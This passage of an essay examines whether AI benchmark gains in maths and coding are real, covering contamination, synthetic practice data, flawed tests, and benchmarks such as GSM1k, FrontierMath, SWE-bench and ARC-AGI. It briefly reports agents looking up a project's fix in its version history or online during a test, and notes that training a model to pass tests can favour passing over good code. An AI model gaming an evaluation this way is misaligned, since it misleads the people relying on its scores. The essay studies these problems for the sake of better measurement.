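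None of these adjustments reliably removes the advantage of having memorised test items, because a model may retain most of those answers after further training. Evaluators therefore need to check for contamination as well as give models equal preparation.

### Potential and present ability

One objection to equal finetuning is that it measures what a model could learn to do, while people use models as they are. An employer who needs a bookkeeper this week will hire the trained applicant, even if an untrained one could catch up after a month's course. By the same reasoning, a benchmark should measure what a model can do now.

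Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept the distinction and recommend direct testing to judge whether a model is ready for use, and equal preparation to judge its potential. In one version of their abstract, they also recommend making equal preparation a default part of benchmarking. They point out that companies often adapt models before using them and that no benchmark matches an application exactly. If two tests of the same skill rank models differently, a direct score on either poorly predicts how the models will do on a third task.

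Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. Equal finetuning is likewise meant to give every model the same preparation.

This works well for comparing models that someone intends to finetune. It is less convincing as a way of deciding whether a gain is real, because practice can really improve a skill. The answer depends on whether people want that skill for its own sake. Hardly anyone needs a model to choose between four listed options, so removing the advantage of practice with that format makes MMLU a better test of knowledge. Fixing software is something many people need, so a model that has learned to do it through practice is more useful to them than one that could learn but hasn't yet.

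A model can also score below its ability because it lacks practice. Wang and Heckel found that base models at first scored poorly on a benchmark of clinical decisions, but were about as accurate as doctors after the same kind of preparation. A hospital would still be unwise to use the base models without that preparation.

### What a developer would have to report

No single test can settle whether a score is inflated, so an outsider needs enough information to apply several. For a benchmark score in a model release, that would include:

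- The cutoff date for each stage of training. A model whose pretraining data ends in January may have had post-training on problems from June, and a before-and-after comparison with the wrong date is worthless.
- The origin of any benchmark-like synthetic data: the seed questions, the models that wrote it, how much there was and how many passes the model made over it. It should also cover the practice sets of benchmarks.
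- The filtering method, the number of items it flagged for each benchmark, and the score without those items. Searching for reworded items as well as shared text would make this much more informative.
- The benchmarks that guided the choice of training data, and the number of model variants tested on them.
- Scores on a matched fresh set and on a control benchmark of the same skill, with standard errors. The developer should choose both before seeing the results.
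- The result of training a smaller model with and without the benchmark-like data. This is probably the most direct evidence a developer could offer, although the effect may differ at full size.

Outsiders would still have to take much of this on trust. They could run CoDeC if they had access to token probabilities, and they could give competing models the same preparation if they were allowed to finetune them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt consider it a fault of the provider, rather than of their method, if a provider refuses to allow finetuning. They also want new benchmarks to come with practice data. A developer who can't open a model to everyone could let an independent auditor search the training data and run the comparisons, then publish the results, including any assumptions behind an adjusted score.

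## How much of the progress in maths survives new questions?

In maths, researchers can often check directly for inflated scores by asking models new questions. They have done so at nearly every level of difficulty, from grade-school arithmetic to problems that no mathematician had solved.

### Grade-school problems

By June 2024, the best models were scoring over 95% on GSM8K, and many people in the field suspected that some models had trained on the test problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by building GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems matched to GSM8K. Human writers each looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from any language model. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded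 any problem where the two answers differed. They then removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

GSM1k seems to match GSM8K well. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, a different group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

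The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 points. The paper's first version reported a larger maximum, so older accounts overstate the effect. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both sets.

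For a model that scores around 80%, the difference between its scores on GSM8K and the new questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone. A 2-point drop in a single model could therefore be chance, but a consistent drop across a whole family of models is hard to explain that way. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems, which suggests that some of them had partly memorised it. The correlation was only moderate, so memorisation probably doesn't fully explain the drops.

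The leading models may show no gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic that leaked answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model that can already solve nearly all such problems also has little to gain from leaked answers. The missing gap is therefore good evidence that these models could do grade-school maths, but very weak evidence that their training data was clean.

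Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size.

GSM1k can't detect whether a model has learned GSM8K's conventions, because the people who wrote its questions imitated those conventions. Models score lower on Factory-GSM, and newer models' lead on GSM8K disappeared after equal finetuning, which suggests that this limitation matters.

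### Reciting competition problems

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did unusually well on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a model reproduced the rest of the text exactly. AMC is an easier contest that feeds into AIME, and the May 2025 edition of the LiveMathBench benchmark came out after Qwen2.5.

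| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maths version of Qwen2.5 also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model can occasionally guess how a problem ends, but not for half the test. On LiveMathBench, the same Qwen model answered just 2% of the truncated problems.

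This discovery undermined some surprising claims about reinforcement learning. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5's maths scores rose even when the training rewarded answers at random or rewarded wrong ones. The same methods did little for Llama. One possible explanation was that Qwen had so much latent mathematical ability that almost any training would bring it out. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was bringing out memorised answers instead.

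They tested this on RandomCalculation, a set of long arithmetic expressions that a program generates from random numbers, so no model can have seen them before. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. On MATH-500 itself, much of the apparent gain seems to have come from adapting to the test's format, since training mostly brought the model up to a score it could already reach under the most favourable settings.

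Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than latent ability, explains the strange results. I think the claim about contamination is well supported, but the experiment doesn't fully rule out latent ability.

RandomCalculation's questions are new, but they also differ in kind from those in MATH-500. They are long calculations with awkward decimals, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with them. A fresh set of competition problems would have been a closer comparison. Still, anyone who studies reinforcement learning using only Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 can't tell new reasoning from memorized answers, and Wu and colleagues sensibly recommend using clean benchmarks and several model families.

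### Contests with new problems every year

Annual contests supply new problems at no cost to AI researchers. The table above shows the benefit, as both Qwen models could recite part of AIME 2024 but none of AIME 2025, which took place after their release.

*MathArena* (2025) has systematically tested over 50 models on 162 new problems from seven contests held in 2025. It confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks, but also found substantial progress on the new problems. So memorised answers can't account for most of what the better models achieved.

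A new contest can still contain old problems. At least 7 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions had reportedly been online in some form before the contest. If a model had memorised all seven and could solve 60% of the others, its expected score would be about 69%, or nine points too high. An error of that size could change a model's ranking but would not make a weak model look strong.

Comparing a model's scores on one year's AIME and the next, such as 2025 and 2026, gives limited evidence of contamination. Each contest has only 30 problems, so if a model can solve 80% of them, its score has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between years has a standard error of about 10. The contests also vary in difficulty. For both reasons, a model could score 15 points lower on the newer contest without any contamination, or show no drop despite a fair amount of it. Pooling 162 problems, as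 *MathArena* does, reduces the standard error of a score to about 3 points.

### FrontierMath and who could see it

Most FrontierMath problems are private, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of them. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, started its hardest level, Tier 4, with 50 problems and published two as samples. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has access to 28 of the other 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch holds out the remaining 20.

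When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had managed, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

OpenAI's models may have benefited from the problems the company could see, but the early results couldn't show whether they did. GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems over two runs. If access made no difference, about three of the eight should have come from the held-out 20, but anything from one to five would have been unsurprising.

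The held-out problems are much more informative at a score of 97.6%. The current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, seven fewer than the original. Even if all seven removed problems came from the held-out portion, 13 held-out problems would remain, provided that Epoch hasn't given OpenAI access to more of them. A model that misses only one problem in the whole set must have solved at least 12 of those 13. OpenAI could have used the visible problems as a guide for making similar practice material, but those problems can't have supplied the held-out answers.

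Epoch reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43 in June 2026, when it released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Models get no credit for correct solutions when the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. For example, if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would correspond to about 9% on the problems without such errors.

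The correction therefore explains very little of the rise to 97.6%. It matters much more for small differences, because a gap of a few points between two models means nothing if they took different versions of the test. Testing conditions vary too. GPT-5 Pro got the same score in the web app as in Epoch's standard setup, but it didn't solve all the same problems.

### Problems without published answers

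Research problems with unpublished answers are a stricter test. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, ten problems from their unpublished work. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and solved five, according to the headline of Harvey (2026), *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the model can't have found the answers in its training data unless someone had solved the same problems elsewhere.

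Open problems have no known answers that could leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 questions posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős problems, chose ones he considered both difficult and important. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

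GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in extra attempts with larger budgets and different setups. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in two of four, while 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Epoch spent over $220,000 to get the five solutions, including the cost of failed attempts.

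Tier 4 and the Erdős problems set different tasks, so the 3% is not the true value behind the 97.6% on Tier 4. Every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knew, and the model only has to produce that answer. The mathematicians who tried the Erdős problems had failed to solve them, and the model has to write a complete formal proof. Writing that proof can be harder than finding the idea. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines.

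By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI earlier that month. These results are useful evidence because Bloom had chosen the list beforehand, so OpenAI couldn't limit it to problems its model had solved. But models trained after the solutions appeared may have seen them, so Epoch plans to compare those models only on the remaining problems.

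Whether a problem is still open also needs checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. His website used "open" to mean only that he wasn't aware of a solution.

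### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open maths problems. The company says it had expanded its tests on such problems after its existing maths benchmarks saturated (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the manuscripts' claims as full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

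The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, so fully solving 63% of 372 would be a success rate of about 6%. That rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and outsiders can't check it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures as well. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that other mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself. If so, some of these problems may have received little human attention, and solving them would be less impressive than solving ones on Bloom's list.

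Independent verification is far from complete. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* says the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in the two that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

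A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the accepted rules. People still have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem, and as of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so for the whole collection. This should be easy in some cases. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so a mismatch is unlikely. An outsider has also replicated the Lean check.

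In September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

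Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Whether or not the allegation is true, an open problem can still be contaminated, because a model could learn from unpublished partial work on it.

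In late October, OpenAI also claimed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, a disproof of a central assumption about how fast algorithms can be, and a construction of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. It released the first two for checking straight away but initially withheld the third, which runs to 1,147 pages and is now public. A blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, rejects claims that the material on pure Yang–Mills theory solves half of the corresponding prize problem.

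In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced an AI-assisted proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) puts the proof at 17 million lines of code. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, some members of the Lean community are fully confident that the proof is correct, but experts are still assessing it. Another summary, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), says researchers have already verified the proof, but it doesn't name them or explain what they checked.

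## How much of the progress in coding survives new tasks?

Coding benchmarks test three kinds of work: writing a short function, solving a contest problem and repairing real software. Developers can train models on all three, but test answers, or something close to them, end up in training data more easily for some kinds than for others.

HumanEval (164 handwritten problems) and MBPP (about 1,000) test whether a model can write short functions. Such functions are so common that every MBPP test item had a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. The leading models solve nearly all the problems in both benchmarks, so a new high score on either is weak evidence of progress.

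LiveCodeBench tests models on contest problems, which draw on a stock of standard algorithms. As described earlier, models' scores drop on problems released after their training cutoffs, so only the scores on those later problems are a fair guide to progress. Practice on similar problems can still raise these scores, and they are imprecise for a recent model because few problems have come out since its cutoff. With 60 new problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points.

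SWE-bench tests software repair, using 2,294 bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 public Python projects. The model gets an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem and doesn't break anything else. Finding one faulty line among hundreds of files takes more than a memorised algorithm. However, the issues, fixes and tests were all on GitHub before they became a benchmark.

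### Producing bugs in bulk

Real repair tasks are slow to collect, because each one needs a clear issue, a fix with tests and an old version of the project that still runs. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the process by starting with working software and breaking it:

1. An AI agent, here a language model that can edit files and run commands, installs a public project and runs its tests. A person checks the setup, which takes about seven minutes.
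2. A language model or a simple program introduces a fault, for example by rewriting a function, deleting a condition or undoing an old fix.
3. The tests run again. If at least one test that used to pass now fails, the fault becomes a task. About half of the candidates met this condition.
4. A language model looks at the fault and a failing test, then writes an issue in the style of GitHub.
5. A strong model attempts the repair. If the tests pass, the record of its work can become a training example for a weaker model.

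Suppose an online shop lists 20 products per page, and the program changes a "less than or equal to" sign so that the last page disappears. A test that requests the last page now fails. The new issue describes the missing products, and the weaker model is trained on a record of the stronger one finding the paging code, reproducing the fault and correcting the sign.

The researchers made 50,137 tasks from 128 projects this way. This took about 20 hours of human work and $1,360, which included issue descriptions for only 10,000 of the bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 repair attempts, and 36% succeeded. Training on 5,016 of the successful attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Claude itself scored 58.2% with the same agent software.

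None of the 50,137 tasks came from SWE-bench's 12 projects, so the model can't have learned the test answers from this data. Part of the gain probably came from learning how to work as an agent, such as when to search, run tests and submit. In a smaller experiment, these habits depended heavily on how the training issues were written. A model trained on issues written by a language model tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 test runs, compared with 127 for a model trained on issues that included the failing test.

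The SWE-smith model's advantage over GPT-4o was much smaller on a benchmark that looks less like its training data. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in which the average fix changes 107 lines across four files, while the median SWE-smith bug changes five lines. On Verified, the SWE-smith model scored 40.2% and GPT-4o scored 23.0% with the same agent software. On Pro's public tasks, they scored 6.8% and 4.9%. Nearly every model scores much lower on Pro, and Deng and colleagues didn't test the Qwen model without the extra training, so how much that training improved its Pro score is unknown.

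Developers can also create synthetic bugs in the same projects a benchmark uses. Yang and colleagues trained their model further on 700 repairs to SymPy, a maths library that is part of SWE-bench, using code that predates the test issues. Its score on 22 SymPy tasks rose from 33.3% to 42.4% and fell slightly elsewhere. The gain is about two tasks, so it could be chance. But a developer could do the same for all 12 SWE-bench projects without including any test items, and n-gram filters wouldn't catch it.

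Newer methods can produce a practically unlimited supply of such tasks. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 13,407 real fixes from 688 projects to train a small model to turn correct code back into faulty code. The model could then plant realistic bugs in other software. After 200 attempts per file, 88% of the usable bugs were still distinct.

### From 33% to 97%

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. CodeSOTA's tracker, *SWE-bench Verified Agentic*, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. By October, Chen and colleagues had reported 97.0% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's lighter models.

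Some of this rise came from the agent programs built around the models. In the scores that Yang and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 33.6% with one agent program and 53.0% with another, and GPT-4o ranged from 23.0% to 38.8%. A developer can therefore gain many points without changing the model, and a curve that combines results from different programs doesn't measure the models alone.

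### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 after auditing the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the tests for one repair to Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't give that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked features that the issue never mentioned.

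Flaws of this kind make models look worse than they are. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. If no one could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 83.6%.

Contamination has the opposite effect. To check for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the material. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so we can't tell from the audit how much the exposure raised their scores.

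The two problems also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix has a big advantage when the tests require unstated details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django, a web framework, had added it around version 4.1. It's debatable whether this is contamination, because reading Django's release notes would give a programmer the same advantage and make them better at the job.

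The scores above 90% are more suspect. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passes at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have memorised fixes, but it could also have guessed the expected details from the project's conventions. The flawed tasks may also be solvable, since the audit included any task that o3 solved only some of the time. Even so, a rise from 85% to 97% is poor evidence of better programming.

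### The replacement had similar problems

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Pro's public tasks come from projects with licences that restrict reuse of their code, and Deng and colleagues hoped these licences would keep the code out of training data. OpenAI found far fewer signs of memorisation in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

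By July 2026, however, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents with human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because the reviews covered only flagged tasks.

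If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. One reason is that some of Pro's tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review found it in only 4.1%. Faulty grading can therefore inflate a score even if the model has never seen the test. The other passes on broken tasks could come from good guesses or from leaked answers, which this audit didn't examine.

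The 57-point rise also seems to come partly from looser limits on steps and spending. The starting figure of 23.3% matches a GPT-5 result from a test limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 on its high setting scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in their main results. The higher public scores come from runs with up to 250 steps and no cost limit, according to *SWE-Bench Pro*, a page from Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark.

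Agents can also find answers during the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that looked up the fix in a project's version history or searched for the repaired code online. CAIS hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, and Epoch AI takes similar precautions on SWE-bench Verified. Without such precautions, a score could be inflated even if the training data were clean.

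### Private code

SWE-bench Pro's commercial set has 276 tasks from startups' private code, so it is the most direct check for leaked answers. The first six rows of this table are from Deng and colleagues' 2025 tests, which apparently used the same limits for both sets. The last row is from *SWE-bench Pro*, a summary of the leaderboards in October 2026 by the software company Morph.

| Model | Public tasks (%) | Commercial tasks (%) |
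|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 |

Under matching limits, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 8 points lower on the private commercial code than on the public tasks. Its 42.7% on the public tasks in the main results was measured under different limits, so comparing the commercial score with that figure would make the drop look like 34 points.

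Every model in the table did worse on private code. The standard error of each difference is at most about 3.5 points, so the larger drops are unlikely to be chance. But they may have nothing to do with contamination. The commercial tasks come from different companies' software and may be harder, or one set may have more tests that are too lenient or too strict.

The change over time is more informative. The best score on the commercial set was 17.8% in 2025, and a year later Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached 51.5%. Looser limits and practice on similar tasks from other projects may explain some of the increase, but memorised fixes can't unless the startups' code leaked. Muse Spark's score on the private tasks was 84% of its public score, compared with 61% for GPT-5 on its high setting, so there is no sign here that the newest models depend more on public answers.

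Muse Spark leads both leaderboards partly because they omit several competitors. Morph notes that neither lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1. The 89.9% reported for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a collection of developers' own results, and the model has no matching score on private code.

### Newer issues and newly planted bugs

Another way to avoid leaked answers is to use issues too recent to be in the training data. SWE-rebench does this, and tests every model with the same simple agent program. By June 2026 it had grown to 860 tasks in monthly batches (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*).

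Early results suggested substantial inflation. According to *SWE-rebench*, Paper Notes' summary of the original paper, DeepSeek's V3 model from March 2025 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench but 21.3% on the newer tasks. An earlier version scored about 35% on SWE-bench and 21% on the newer tasks. The update appeared to improve the model only on the older benchmark, although the 5-point difference between versions could be chance.

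The gap is hard to measure precisely, as Claude Opus 4.6's scores show. CodeSOTA lists the model at 80.8% on Verified. On SWE-rebench, it scored 51.7% in January 2026 according to AI-Radar, and 65.3% in February according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. Its shortfall on new tasks was therefore 29.1 points in January and 15.5 in February. The January batch had only 48 tasks and the February batch 57, so each score has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. AI Productivity reports that the organisers also dropped an 80-step limit and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt between the two batches.

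Top models with similar Verified scores differ by almost six points on the February tasks. AI Productivity interprets this spread as a clue to how some of them got their Verified scores, but 57 tasks are too few to support that conclusion. The overall rise in scores on fresh tasks is more convincing evidence of progress. A leading open model scored 21% in 2025, and the best models scored above 60% a year later. The tasks and conditions changed, but probably not enough to explain a threefold increase.

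*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a similar benchmark built from newer issues. The best agent tested solved 22.96% of new issues from SWE-bench's own 12 projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller. This is consistent with developers having tuned their systems to SWE-bench's projects. Models may also know those projects better because people write about them more, and that knowledge would also help with real work on them.

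*SWE-at-Scale* compares scores on original and new bugs in the same software. For each Verified task, the researchers took the repaired code and had a language model add a new bug to the functions or classes that the original fix had changed. The middle column below gives the range of scores on these new bugs across the three models used to write them. DeepSWE is a newer, harder benchmark designed by human experts.

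| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New bugs in the same places | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 97.0 | 64–67 | 58.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0 | 52–59 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.8 | 75–80 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6 | 36–56 | 24.3 |

Qwen's model repaired 97% of the original bugs but failed to repair a third of the small new ones nearby. Some of this gap is probably inflation, but some may come from incomplete issue descriptions. A language model wrote each new issue using one failing test, so the description of a bug that breaks several things may mention only one. Chen and colleagues treat low scores on their own synthetic tasks as a sign that the tasks are challenging, but unclear tasks would produce low scores too. The table does show that high Verified scores are a poor guide to which model is better, since a different model comes first in each column.

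Scores are still rising on tasks written for the newest models. Snorkel AI (2026), which sells training and evaluation data, reports that Claude Opus 5 passes the tests on 62.1% of the tasks in its Senior SWE-Bench. That is 40% more tasks than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, which implies that the older model passed about 44%. Because a patch can pass every test and still be bad work, Snorkel AI also reports a separate "tasteful" solve rate that accounts for code quality.

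### Would the project accept the patch?

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench to judge AI-written patches. Its study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), covers 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

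Maintainers don't always agree on what good work is, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If they accepted a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than under SWE-bench's automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjusted figure is fairer if the maintainers rejected human patches because their taste was inconsistent, but it could be too generous to the models if those patches had real faults.

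METR mostly assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated tests. This could have exaggerated the gap, since OpenAI found that some tests reject correct fixes. But when maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one, and correcting for this hardly changed the results.

The gap between the automated score and adjusted acceptance may also have been growing, by an estimated 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). METR considers this weak evidence, and the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when it included only models that were the best at their release. The study therefore provides much better evidence that automated scores overstate performance than that they overstate the rate of progress.

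Memorised fixes probably don't explain the gap. A model that recited the original human patch would be submitting code the project had already accepted, so memorisation should make maintainers more likely to accept its patches. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches suggest that the tests measure too little. Some patches didn't properly solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests missed this. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which the tests don't check.

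Training could still have made the problem worse. If a developer rewards a model whenever its patch passes the tests, the training doesn't encourage code that people can easily read and maintain. That would be a form of benchmaxxing even if all the practice tasks were new. METR's study can't show whether this happened, because it didn't compare models with different training. It also gave each model a single attempt without feedback, whereas a human developer can normally revise a patch after review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

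A test that doesn't measure code quality can also hide progress. METR found that most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which SWE-bench doesn't score.

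## Did puzzles designed to resist practice resist synthetic data?

Models, like people, get better at maths and programming with practice. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles he had designed so that practice wouldn't help. The set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since added ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

A task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of grids. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a miniature example, invented for illustration:

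```
Example 1            Example 2            New grid

3 0 0     0 0 0      0 3 0     0 0 0      6 0 3
0 6 0  →  0 0 0      0 6 0  →  0 3 0      0 0 3  →  ?
0 0 0     3 6 0      0 0 0     0 6 0      0 6 0
```

The digits stand for colours, with 0 for an empty cell. Coloured cells drop as far as they can, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 0 3 and 6 6 3. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and the rules in ARC-AGI-2 often have several steps. People take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

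Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that it should be impossible to prepare for any of the tasks. Each task follows a different rule, and solving it takes only basic concepts that children have by about age four, such as what an object is.

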